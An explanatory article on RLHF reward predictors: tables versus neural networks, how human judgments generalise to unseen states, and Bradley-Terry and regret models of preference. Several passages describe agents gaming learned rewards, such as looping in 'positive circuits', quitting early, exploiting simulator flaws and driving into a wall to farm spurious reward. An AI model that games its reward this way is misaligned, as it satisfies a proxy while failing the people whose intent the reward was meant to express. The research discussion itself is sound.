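# Reward predictors trained from human feedback: tables, neural networks and their errors on unseen states

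## What is a reward predictor, and why do agents need one?

A reward predictor is a function, fitted to human feedback, that estimates how much a person would value something an agent does. It takes an input, which may be a moment in a video game, a robot's movement or a chatbot's whole answer, and outputs a single number. Engineers train the agent on that number because human judgment is slow and expensive to collect. People who work on language models usually call it a reward model.

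Reward predictors come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Traditionally, a designer writes the rule that computes the reward. For a game with a score, that rule is mostly given, but nobody has a good rule for judging whether a table is clean or an answer is helpful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets the reward from people's judgments instead. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) report in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that fitting a reward predictor to those judgments and training the agent on it had become the dominant way of doing this.

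### A robot on nine squares

Suppose a cleaning robot works on a floor of nine squares. It starts on square A, its charging dock is on I, and there is a puddle on E.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | G: 0 | H: 0 | I (dock): +3 |
| Middle | D: 0 | E (puddle): −1 | F: 0 |
| Bottom | A (start): 0 | B: 0 | C: 0 |

The robot's state is the square it stands on. Its actions are the moves up, down, left and right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. Each move earns the reward written on the square where the robot ends up, and the run ends when the robot reaches the dock. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing actions. It can give each square one fixed move or a set of probabilities over the moves.

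A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from the start of a run to its end, and a segment is any continuous stretch of one. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards possibly counting for less. Kaufmann and colleagues write it as

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h)$$

where $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and action at step $h$, $H$ is the number of steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$ timing makes no difference. Six routes lead from A to I in the minimum of four moves. Two of them keep to the edge and have a return of 3, while the other four cross the puddle and have a return of 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the dock, reached on the fourth move, counts for only $3 \times 0.9^3$, or about 2.19, and a robot that dawdles gets less still. A reinforcement learning algorithm looks for the policy with the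 highest expected return, so here it should find one of the two dry routes.

Without the numbers on the floor, a person watching the robot still knows that the dock is good and the puddle bad, but the robot can learn this only from what the person tells it. The true reward is the reward that the person's judgments are meant to express. Experimenters who work with simulated tasks often know the true reward but hide it from the agent, then use it to check how well the agent did. Outside such experiments, nobody has it written down. A predictor for this floor could be a table of nine numbers or a formula that computes a value from the square's position. Either way, the robot trains on the predicted rewards without access to the true ones.

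### Why a person cannot score every step

On this floor, a person could score every case, since eight squares with four moves each make only 32. A person couldn't do this for larger tasks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) write in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Their Atari agents trained for 50 million timesteps at 15 timesteps per second of play, which is about 926 hours for a single run of one game. A person would need nearly 39 days without sleep to watch a run that a computer completes in about a day.

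In the same work, Christiano and colleagues estimated that the computing for one run cost about 25 dollars, and five hours of human labelling about 36 dollars at the US minimum wage. At that wage, watching all 926 hours would cost about 6,700 dollars, and the viewer would have to score fifteen timesteps every second. Instead, the predictor supplied the reward for every timestep, and people compared 5,500 pairs of 25-timestep clips, which covered at most 0.55% of what the agent did.

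Even in toy tasks, an agent can act too fast for a person to judge each action. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, a framework in which a trainer watches an agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. In Tetris, the agent placed less than one piece a second, so trainers could respond to individual actions. In Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, and no trainer could keep up. Knox and Stone therefore spread the credit for each key press over the actions of roughly the preceding half second. They also fitted a model to the key presses instead of using them directly as the reward, and the agent acted on the model whether or not the trainer was paying attention.

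For many tasks, writing a good reward rule by hand seems to be harder than it looks. A rule for scrambling an egg would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation tends to produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Kaufmann and colleagues collect examples, including agents that exploited flaws in a simulator and agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. Demonstrations require a person who can do the task, which is difficult when the robot has many joints and a body very different from a human's. Judging the robot's behaviour takes less skill than demonstrating it. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, and it's not clear how anyone would have written that reward by hand.

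Human judges also make mistakes, which an agent may learn to exploit. Kaufmann and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about how far human feedback solves the problem of badly specified rewards.

### The loop: act, judge, refit

The method of Christiano and colleagues runs three processes side by side:

1. The agent acts. Its policy chooses actions, the predictor attaches a reward to each step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total.
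2. A person judges. A program picks pairs of segments from the agent's behaviour and shows them as clips one or two seconds long. The person marks the better clip or a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair. One judgment takes three to five seconds.
3. A fitting procedure adjusts the predictor to the judgments collected so far, and the new version goes back to supply the reward for the acting agent.

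The processes run independently, so the agent keeps practising while the person is away. The first clips show random behaviour because the agent hasn't learned anything yet; in the Atari experiments, 500 comparisons came from an untrained policy. The person then judges clips less often, but continues throughout training because the agent keeps getting into situations that the early clips didn't contain.

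Kaufmann and colleagues describe a generic version of the loop, which alternates between fitting the predictor and acting. They point out that keeping these steps separate lets the policy train on the many stretches of behavior that nobody has judged, while the predictor trains on the far smaller number that have been judged. They also note that the reward changes while the agent is learning from it, which makes the policy harder to train.

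For example, in one turn of the loop, the robot wanders around the nine squares and the program cuts out two segments that lead from B to F, one through C and the other through the puddle on E. The person prefers the dry one. Fitting the predictor to this choice raises the predicted reward of C relative to that of E, and the policy begins to favour C.

People are not perfectly consistent, and another viewer, or the same one an hour later, might have picked the wet clip. The fit therefore needs an assumption about how choices depend on rewards. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

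$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

Here $P(1 \succ 2)$ is the probability that a person prefers segment 1 to segment 2, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards of the two segments. The dry segment totals 0 and the wet one −1, so the difference is 1 and the formula gives a 73% chance that the person prefers the dry segment. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

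The formula uses only the difference between the two totals, so adding 10 to both would not change the result. This is one reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats a reward model as a proxy and not as an absolute measure. It also advises reading the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, which seems right because people don't apply a logistic function when they compare two clips.

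Maximum likelihood fitting chooses the predicted rewards that make people's actual judgments most probable. If 73 out of 100 viewers picked the dry clip, the fit puts the predicted reward for C about 1 above that for E, because any other gap would make that split less likely.

### From key presses to language models

TAMER (2009) used a linear model of the trainer's approval. Its agent took whichever action the model predicted would earn the most immediate approval, without adding up future reward, on the theory that the trainer had already considered the long-term effects. Between 2011 and 2014 several groups used comparisons instead of ratings. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) had an expert rank a robot's demonstrations and fitted a linear score to the share of time the robot spent in each kind of sensor-and-motor state. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer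 and Sebag, 2012) selected the demonstrations more carefully and found a couple of dozen rankings enough for Mountain Car and a simulated cancer treatment. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) used short clips instead of whole demonstrations, but it inferred a hidden target policy, not a reward, and a program played the expert. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) explicitly allowed for the user's errors. All of these relied on simple functions of features that either a designer had chosen or a clustering program had extracted from the robot's log. The 2017 work replaced these functions with deep neural networks, with Atari screen images as input and paid contractors as judges. OpenAI researchers then applied the method to language models, first for continuing and summarising text and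 later for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

For a language model, the state is usually the prompt and the action is the complete answer, and the predictor scores the two together. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as one part of post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text. Post-training now also uses rewards that a program can verify. The original reason for using human judgments still applies to much of what people ask of these systems. As Lambert notes, what they want is often implicit and easier to judge than to write down as an exact reward.

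### The states that nobody has judged

If people judge half a percent of what an agent does, the predictor has to estimate the reward for the rest, some of which will look little like the judged part. Suppose that all the judged clips of the cleaning robot come from two routes, A-B-C-F-I and A-B-E-F-I. Squares D, G and H then appear in no clip. Their true reward is 0, but if the predictor gives G a reward of 5, the best policy according to the predictor is to go to G and keep driving into the wall there until the run ends, collecting 5 each time.

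Early researchers had already run into the problem of unseen states. Knox and Stone chose a linear model partly because they wanted their learning algorithm to generalise to every state the trainer had not seen. In the 2011 system of Akrour and colleagues, any sensor-and-motor state that the robot had not yet discovered had a weight of 0. Finding one therefore added nothing to the predicted return, so the researchers had to add a separate bonus for behaving differently from before.

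Christiano and colleagues fitted a predictor only to human comparisons from the beginning of training, then let the agent keep learning from it. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. They explain that as the agent's policy improved, it reached a different mix of states from the one people had judged, so the predictor had captured only part of the true reward. Any agent that is learning will change which states it visits, and the predictor still predicts a reward for the new states, even if nobody has judged any like them.

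## What is the difference between a table and a parametric predictor?

A predictor has to output a number for squares D, G and H even though nobody has judged them, and that number depends on how the predictor stores what it has learned. A tabular predictor stores a separate number for each state:

$$\hat r(s) = \theta_s$$

Here $\hat r(s)$ is the predicted reward of state $s$, and $\theta_s$ is the table's entry for that state. The table for the cleaning robot's floor needs nine entries, and the program predicts the reward of C by looking up the third entry. If the reward also depends on the action, the table needs one entry for each pair of a state and an action.

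A parametric predictor computes its output with a formula whose adjustable numbers, the parameters, serve every state. The simplest kind is a linear function of features:

$$\hat r(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots + w_d\phi_d(s) = w^\top \phi(s)$$

A feature $\phi_i(s)$ is a number that describes the state, such as the robot's distance from the dock, and the weight $w_i$ sets how much that feature counts. Fitting changes only the weights.

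A neural network learns its features as well. It passes the input through several layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The last layer of a reward predictor is usually a linear function of the features that the earlier layers compute. Christiano and colleagues used a small network of this kind, with two layers of 64 units, for their simulated robots.

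The linear predictor is therefore the middle case, and theorists like it because they can prove results about it. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) model a language model's reward predictor as linear in fixed features. Engineers usually get these features by removing the last layer of a pretrained model. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao note that this is a simplification, since the builders of InstructGPT could keep training the earlier layers too.

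### A table is a linear predictor with one feature per state

Suppose the robot's floor has nine features, one for each square, and each feature equals 1 on its own square and 0 everywhere else. The input for C is then

$$\phi(C) = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)$$

Engineers call a vector like this, with a single 1 marking the state, a one-hot vector. Multiplying it by the weights gives $w_3$, so the linear formula is a table lookup. Any result that holds for all linear predictors therefore holds for tables too.

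It also means that a table has parameters, its entries, so a statistician could fairly call it parametric. The difference is that no two states share an entry. Some predictors fall between the two. If the nine squares had only three features, one for each row of the floor, G, H and I would share a weight, and anything a person taught the predictor about the dock would apply equally to the other two squares in its row.

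### How one judgment spreads

Suppose a person rates state $s$ at $y$, and let $\delta = y - \hat r(s)$ be the error in the current prediction. The gradient $\nabla \hat r(s)$ lists how fast the prediction at $s$ changes as each parameter changes. A standard training step adds $\alpha\,\delta\,\nabla \hat r(s)$ to the parameters, where $\alpha$ is a small step size. The prediction at any state $s'$ then changes by about

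$$\Delta \hat r(s') \approx \alpha\,\delta\;\nabla \hat r(s')^\top \nabla \hat r(s)$$

The last part is the inner product of the two gradients, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. If the same parameters affect the predictions at both states in the same direction, the inner product is positive and the two predictions rise or fall together. If the inner product is zero, the prediction at $s'$ does not change.

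Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) derive this rule in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*. Their subject is Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the long-run value of each action, but the same derivation works for rewards. The inner product, seen as a function of the two states, is known as the neural tangent kernel, and it separates the three kinds of predictor:

- For a table, the gradient at a state is its one-hot vector. The inner product is 1 when $s' = s$ and 0 otherwise.
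- For a linear predictor, the gradient is the feature vector $\phi(s)$. The inner product is $\phi(s')^\top\phi(s)$, which stays the same throughout training, and the rule is exact.
- For a neural network, the gradient depends on the current parameters, so the inner product changes as the network learns. It usually isn't zero, and the rule holds only approximately, for small steps.

Take two squares, the dock I and its neighbour F. Let the linear predictor have two features, the column (−1, 0 or 1 from left to right) and the row (−1, 0 or 1 from bottom to top), so that $\phi(I) = (1, 1)$ and $\phi(F) = (1, 0)$. All predictions start at 0, a person rates the dock at 3, and the step size is 0.1. In the table, the entry for I rises by $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$ and the entry for F doesn't move. In the linear predictor, both weights rise by 0.3, which lifts I by 0.6 and F by 0.3. The same step reaches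 other squares too:

| Square | Features | Change in the table | Change in the linear predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (dock) | (1, 1) | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| F | (1, 0) | 0 | +0.3 |
| E (puddle) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A (start) | (−1, −1) | 0 | −0.6 |

Nobody has rated A, but its prediction has dropped because A is in the opposite corner from I, which was rated well. If training repeats this one rating until the prediction for I reaches 3, both weights end at 1.5. The predictor then gives 1.5 for F and −3 for A, although the true reward of both states is 0.

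More ratings would fix only some of these errors. A table can hold any nine rewards, but the parametric predictor can't. The puddle's features are both 0, so its predicted reward is 0 whatever the weights are, and no pair of weights gives I a reward of 3 while giving F and H a reward of 0.

The problem here is the choice of features. With one feature that marks the dock and another that marks wet floor, two weights describe the rewards on the whole floor exactly. They would also predict the correct reward, −1, for a new puddle on G before anyone had judged it. A table can't do that, because its entry for G changes only when somebody judges G.

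Comparisons spread in much the same way. If a person prefers $s^+$ to $s^-$, one step on the Bradley-Terry model changes the prediction at $s'$ by about

$$\Delta \hat r(s') \approx \alpha\,(1-P)\;\nabla \hat r(s')^\top\big(\nabla \hat r(s^+) - \nabla \hat r(s^-)\big)$$

where $P$ is the probability that the predictor had given to the person's choice. A choice that the predictor already expected therefore changes little. Suppose a person prefers the clip through C to the clip through the puddle on E, with all predictions again at 0 and the same step size. The table raises C by 0.05 and lowers E by 0.05. The predictor with column and row features raises C by 0.1, leaves E alone and lowers G by 0.1, though G appears in neither clip.

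Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) derive the same rule for language models in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* To simplify the mathematics, they train only the last layer. The gradient is then the hidden representation, a vector that the language model computes from the prompt and answer together. Training raises an unseen answer's reward if its vector lines up better with the preferred answer's vector than with the rejected answer's. The answers needn't share words, as long as the model represents similar meanings by similar vectors.

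They tested this with prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred answers were four ways of agreeing, and the rejected ones were four ways of disagreeing. The trained predictors ranked every paraphrase correctly, even though training could change every layer.

Razin and colleagues also trained a second type of predictor on the same data and language models. It computes the reward from how much more probable the answer has become since training began. These predictors ranked the original answers perfectly but got only about 2% of the paraphrased pairs right, far worse than guessing. The last layer of a language model has a separate row of weights for each token (a word or piece of a word). Razin and colleagues prove that if only this layer learns, and all the training answers are one token long, the predictor never learns to rank two tokens that were missing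 from the data, so for those tokens a network with millions of parameters is no more useful than a table.

So sharing some parameters across states doesn't guarantee that a judgment will spread to the right states, and it isn't clear how far it should spread. According to *Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines* (2020), a Q-learning network behaves more like a table when the inner products between different states are small. Its estimates then converge better, but it loses much of the fast learning in large tasks that networks are used for. Reward predictors probably have less trouble converging, because they train on human judgments, while Q-learning trains partly on its own estimates.

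The rule is also more reliable for one small step than for a whole training run. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) notes that the usual theory doesn't fit reinforcement learning well because engineers train on small batches and the data keep changing as new experience comes in.

### Why large tasks rule out a table

A grid of 20 by 20 squares needs a table of 400 entries, which is no trouble at all. Atari games are another matter. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) set the usual format for the input: the program turns each colour frame into a greyscale image, shrinks it, and stacks the last four frames together. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, gives the final size as 84 by 84 pixels and explains that a network needs several frames to detect movement. Christiano and colleagues gave their reward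 predictor the same kind of input. With 256 shades of grey, the number of possible inputs is

$$256^{84 \times 84 \times 4} = 256^{28{,}224} \approx 10^{68{,}000}$$

For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible answers of 100 tokens is

$$50{,}000^{100} \approx 10^{470}$$

and that is for a single prompt.

Most of those Atari inputs are visual noise that no game would display. A fairer count might be the number of patterns the console's working memory can hold. That memory is only 128 bytes, according to DZone's *Playing Atari Games Using RAM State*, but it still has $2^{1024}$ possible patterns, or about $10^{308}$.

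A table could also cover only the inputs that the agent meets. A run of 50 million timesteps would need at most 50 million entries, which an ordinary computer can easily store. But people judged only about half a percent of the timesteps, so nearly all the entries would stay at their starting values unless the same screens kept coming back. Christiano and colleagues instead used a network with roughly 65,000 parameters, assuming its image filters stopped at the edges of the picture. Every comparison adjusted parameters that the network also used for screens nobody had judged.

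### Tables that learn, and grids without tables

A tabular predictor learns from human judgments, just as a neural network does. The rewards printed on the robot's floor were written by hand, but those were the true rewards, not predictions. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) fit a table to comparisons in a multi-armed bandit, a task with a single state and a few actions called arms. Their baseline is the same maximum likelihood fit that engineers use for chatbot reward models, except that each arm has its own number.

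The word "tabular" causes a second confusion because researchers also use it for environments. A tabular environment has few enough states to list, and its reward predictor can be of any kind. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) ran what they call tabular experiments on a closed grid of 20 by 20 cells. The agent that gathered the data kept its value estimates in a table, but the reward predictor was a neural network that took the cell as a one-hot vector of length 400 and had two hidden layers of 32 units each.

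That network has 13,921 parameters, about 35 times as many as a table would need. Of these, 12,800 are first-layer weights that each belong to a single cell. The other 1,121 are shared by all the cells, so a judgment about one cell usually changes the predictions for the rest. The network could reproduce any table of 400 rewards exactly, but it doesn't learn like a table. McKinney and colleagues found spuriously high rewards in parts of the grid that the agent seldom visited. One-hot inputs don't encode which cells are neighbours. At the start of training, the random initial weights therefore determine which predictions change most, and a judgment is no more likely to affect an adjacent cell than a distant one.

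A neural network that predicts rewards on a grid differs from a table even before the first human judgment. *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes such networks on grids of 49 and 225 squares. With initial weights drawn by a common method, the untrained predictions varied widely from square to square. With a table, the programmer can set every entry to zero.

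## What do human ratings and comparisons tell a predictor?

A person watching the cleaning robot can press a key while it moves, grade a clip of it, or choose the better of two clips. Each kind of judgment needs its own loss, the number that the fitting procedure minimizes. Every loss rests on an assumption about what the person meant. If that assumption is wrong, more judgments won't correct it, and tables and neural networks will go wrong in the same way.

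### Approval while the agent acts

TAMER counts each key press as a positive or negative number $H$ and fits a prediction $\hat h(s,a)$ to it. To spread the credit for a late press over recent moves, it gives each move a weight $u$, the probability that the person was responding to that move. *Designing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human Parameter Exploration* (2019) gives the loss for one move as a weighted squared error:

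$$u\,\big[H - \hat h(s,a)\big]^2$$

The weights depend on how long people take to react. *Deep TAMER* (2017), which replaced TAMER's linear model with a neural network, compared a uniform distribution of delays between 0.28 and 4 seconds with a gamma distribution whose mean is about 0.56 seconds. Suppose the cleaning robot makes one move a second and the person presses the disapproval key just as a move ends. Under the uniform distribution, that move gets 19% of the blame and each of the three moves before it gets 27%. Under the gamma distribution, the latest move gets 87%, so if the person was objecting to an earlier move, most of the blame goes to the wrong one.

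Squared error fits the predictions to the numbers that the person gave, so the scale and the zero point seem fixed. It is less clear what the numbers mean. TAMER treats each number as a complete judgment of the move, which can work very well. Knox and Stone (2008) reported that their TAMER agent for Tetris was clearing more than 50 lines a game by its third game.

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm would add up the same numbers over time. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that this causes trouble because people tend to give more positive reward than negative. If a person gives the robot +1 for moving from A to B and −0.5 for moving back, each round trip earns 0.5. A robot that values future reward highly will keep moving between the two squares and never dock. Knox and Stone call such loops "positive circuits".

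### Grades for single clips

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023), people watched one short clip at a time and put it in a class, such as "bad" or "good". The predictor still outputs a reward for each step. The fitting procedure adds up these rewards over each clip and rescales the totals so that the lowest in the data is 0 and the highest is 1. It then places boundaries between the classes so that each class contains as many clips as the person put there.

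Let $x$ be a clip's rescaled total and let class $i$ run from boundary $b_i$ to boundary $b_{i+1}$. The probability that the person chooses class $i$ is

$$Q(i) = \frac{e^{-k(x-b_i)(x-b_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(x-b_j)(x-b_{j+1})}}$$

where a larger $k$ means more consistent ratings. The loss is $-\log Q$ for the class that the person actually chose. With five equally wide classes from "very bad" to "very good", $k = 30$ and $x = 0.3$, the formula gives "bad" a probability of 62% and "very bad" and "ok" 19% each.

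*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) criticises this loss for ignoring the order of the classes, and tries regression on the ratings as an alternative. The criticism seems only partly right, because the order does affect the loss through the clip's position on the line. In this example, the loss is 1.7 if the person rates the clip "ok" and 11.3 if they rate it "very good".

White and colleagues point out that people can say two clips are both bad by grading them, but not by comparing them. Their rescaling loses some of this information. Adding the same constant to every step's reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves $x$ unchanged for clips of equal length. A grade of "bad" therefore puts a clip below those graded "good" but doesn't force its reward below zero. The loss also doesn't require the predictor to rank clips within the same class.

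People can rate clips faster than they can compare them. In a study by White and colleagues, 20 participants spent 30 minutes on each method and gave about 14 ratings a minute, against 8.7 comparisons. Agents trained on the ratings did about as well as those trained on the comparisons in one simulated robot task, and better in another. The participants rated clips using only two classes. When one of the researchers rated clips using two to eight classes, three to seven worked better than two or eight, but that test had only three runs per setting.

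### Comparisons of two clips

For comparisons, the usual loss is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the person's choice. Minimising the sum of these losses is the maximum likelihood fit. (Christiano and colleagues also allowed for occasional random answers.)

Only people's inconsistency determines the scale of the rewards. The fit put the gap between the dry clip and the wet one at about 1 only because 27 of the 100 viewers chose the wet one. If all 100 had chosen the dry clip, a larger gap would always fit better. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where the scale matters. An agent can take a safe option worth 0, or gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. But a perfectly consistent person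 prefers winning to the safe option, and the safe option to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so no number of these comparisons will show whether the agent should gamble.

Comparisons also don't determine the reward's zero point, because they depend only on differences in reward. Adding 1 to every reward on the robot's floor changes no comparison between equally long clips, but it changes the best policy, because each move to an ordinary square now earns 1 and a robot that never docks can collect that forever. A constant has this effect only in tasks that can end early. If every run has the same length, it adds the same amount to every run and the ranking of policies doesn't change. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be part of why researchers so often make their tasks a fixed length.

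### Do people add up rewards?

So far the comparison model has assumed that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards, which researchers call its partial return. Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge its regret instead, meaning how far the agent's decisions in the clip fall short of the best available ones. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected return that any policy can get from state $s$, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the highest it can get after first taking action $a$. The regret of a segment $\sigma$ is

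$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

If chance plays no part in where the agent ends up, this simplifies to

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

The regret model puts these numbers into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the summed rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$, in reverse order because less regret is better:

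$$P_{\text{regret}}(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}_2 - \text{regret}_1)}}$$

To see the two models disagree, suppose every move on the robot's floor also costs 1, as a charge for battery use. From B, the best the robot can do is go through C and F to the dock, for a return of −1 − 1 + 2 = 0. Here are three clips that start at B:

| Clip | Summed reward | Best return from where it ends | Regret |
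|---|---|---|---|
| B-C-F | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| B-E-F (through the puddle) | −3 | 2 | 1 |
| B-A-B (back and forth) | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The summed-reward model predicts that people are indifferent between heading for the dock by the dry route and going back and forth. It gives a 73% chance that they prefer going back and forth to crossing the puddle. The regret model instead gives a 73% chance that they prefer crossing the puddle to going back and forth, because crossing leaves the robot next to the dock.

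The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is doubtful in an unfamiliar task. It also assumes that they judge decisions and not luck, so that a person would mark down an agent for buying a lottery ticket even if the ticket won. The regret and summed-reward models predict the same preferences when outcomes don't depend on chance and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) relies on this, simulating human judgments of whole runs because summed-reward judgments of short clips don't match what people choose. However, using whole runs makes it harder to work out which step led to the preference.

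### Tests on real people

Knox and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 judgments from 50 people.

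The researchers had taught all the participants the rewards, so they could check how well each model predicted the choices. Random guessing gives an average loss of 0.69. On judgments not used to fit the models, the summed-reward model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 54% and 57% for the option the person chose, so the regret model did better, but neither predicted individual choices well. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to favour the clip that left the vehicle better placed, which is perhaps more informative than the losses.

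In a second experiment, Knox and colleagues tested how much an algorithm could learn if people followed each model exactly. They generated 100 random delivery grids and had a program judge pairs of three-move clips, by summed reward in one condition and by regret in the other. They then fitted a reward function to each set of judgments, using the model that had produced them, and computed the best policy for that reward function. Judgments based on regret led to near-optimal policies on more grids at every dataset size, with and without random errors. They also proved that unlimited regret-based comparisons of every possible pair of clips determine which policies are optimal, and that summed-reward comparisons don't always do so.

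When trained on a small number of human judgments, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often than the summed-reward model. With enough judgments, both models always did so on this one grid. However, the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the summed-reward model, and without that batch its policies did worse than moving at random.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether training or a differently worded question could make people follow a chosen model. Their control groups, which received no such push, provide further evidence of how people judge. The table gives the share of each group's choices that each rule predicted correctly, on grids where chance played no part:

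| Control group | People | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked which clip "shows better behavior" | 42 | 48.6% | 55.9% |
| Asked which path they prefer | 10 | 53.7% | 68.8% |
| Same question, space-themed grid | 10 | 60.0% | 72.9% |
| Same question, separate experiment | 9 | 54.8% | 69.9% |

The regret model did better in all four groups, even though the instructions had shown people the running score. But three of the groups were very small, and some of the researchers had also helped propose the regret model. A test by other researchers on a task that doesn't use a grid would therefore be more useful than a fifth group.

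Training people or changing the question they are asked can change how they judge. After Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to compare scores so far, summed reward predicted 75.5% of their choices. Without any training, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" raised the figure from 54.8% to 65.2%. People trained to use summed reward rated their agreement with the rule at only 4.2 out of 7, while those trained to use regret rated theirs at 6.3. Although the summed-reward group followed its rule, rewards fitted to its choices with the summed-reward model led to worse policies than those fitted to the untrained group's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse policies to what summed-reward comparisons leave undetermined.

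Some researchers doubt that viewers know what the best behaviour would be. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between the two, in which people judge both what happens in the clip and where, based on the clip, they think the current policy is likely to take the agent next. This seems more plausible for tasks that viewers couldn't do themselves.

### When advantage is mistaken for reward

If people judge by regret, what has everyone been fitting? Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, start from the fact that both models add up one number per step and put the difference between the totals through the same logistic function. In the summed-reward model that number is the reward. In the regret model it is the optimal advantage,

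$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

which is 0 for a best action and negative for any other. An engineer who fits the usual model to regret-based judgments therefore gets an estimate of the advantage and calls it a reward. For the robot on B, with the battery charge, the two look quite different:

| Move from B | True reward | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right, to C | −1 | 0 |
| Up, to the puddle on E | −2 | −1 |
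| Down, into the wall | −1 | −1 |
| Left, to A | −1 | −2 |

More data would only bring the fit closer to the right-hand column. A table with an entry for every state and action would converge to the advantages, as would a neural network flexible enough to represent them. Knox and colleagues used tables in some of their experiments, so these errors can't come from a network generalising badly.

The mistake is often harmless. With exact advantages, the best action in every state has an advantage of 0, so the highest possible total from any state is also 0, and an agent gets it by always taking a best action. The optimal policies are therefore the same as under the true reward. Learning can even be faster, because the robot on B can tell immediately that right is better than left, although the true rewards of those two moves are equal.

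The harm arises because these comparisons don't fix a zero point. Suppose the fit adds 1.5 to every advantage. Comparisons between clips of equal length don't change, but driving into the wall at B now earns 0.5 each time. An agent that adds up predicted rewards can collect this forever and has no reason to dock, like the robot caught in a positive circuit. If every loop has a negative total instead, the agent hurries to end the run, even in a task where it should keep going. An agent that takes the action with the highest predicted advantage avoids both problems, since adding a constant doesn't change which action is highest.

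In the preprint of this work, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) compared the two ways of acting in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of these the sign of the best loop's total predicted which way of acting would do better. Letting clips continue past the end of a run, with a reward of 0 for every later step, is a partial remedy because it gives the fit a reference point for zero. On 30 random grids, this greatly improved the performance of agents that treated advantage as reward, although the best predicted value in each state still wasn't exactly 0.

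The problem mostly doesn't affect language models. Developers usually have people compare single answers, then train the model to maximise each answer's score separately rather than the total over a conversation. Knox and colleagues point out that an advantage should also be used this way, so the same code is correct under the regret model. The choice of preference model would matter if engineers began adding up scores over several turns. For example, a clarifying question gives the user nothing straight away, and a person who prefers it is probably already counting the better answer it leads to.

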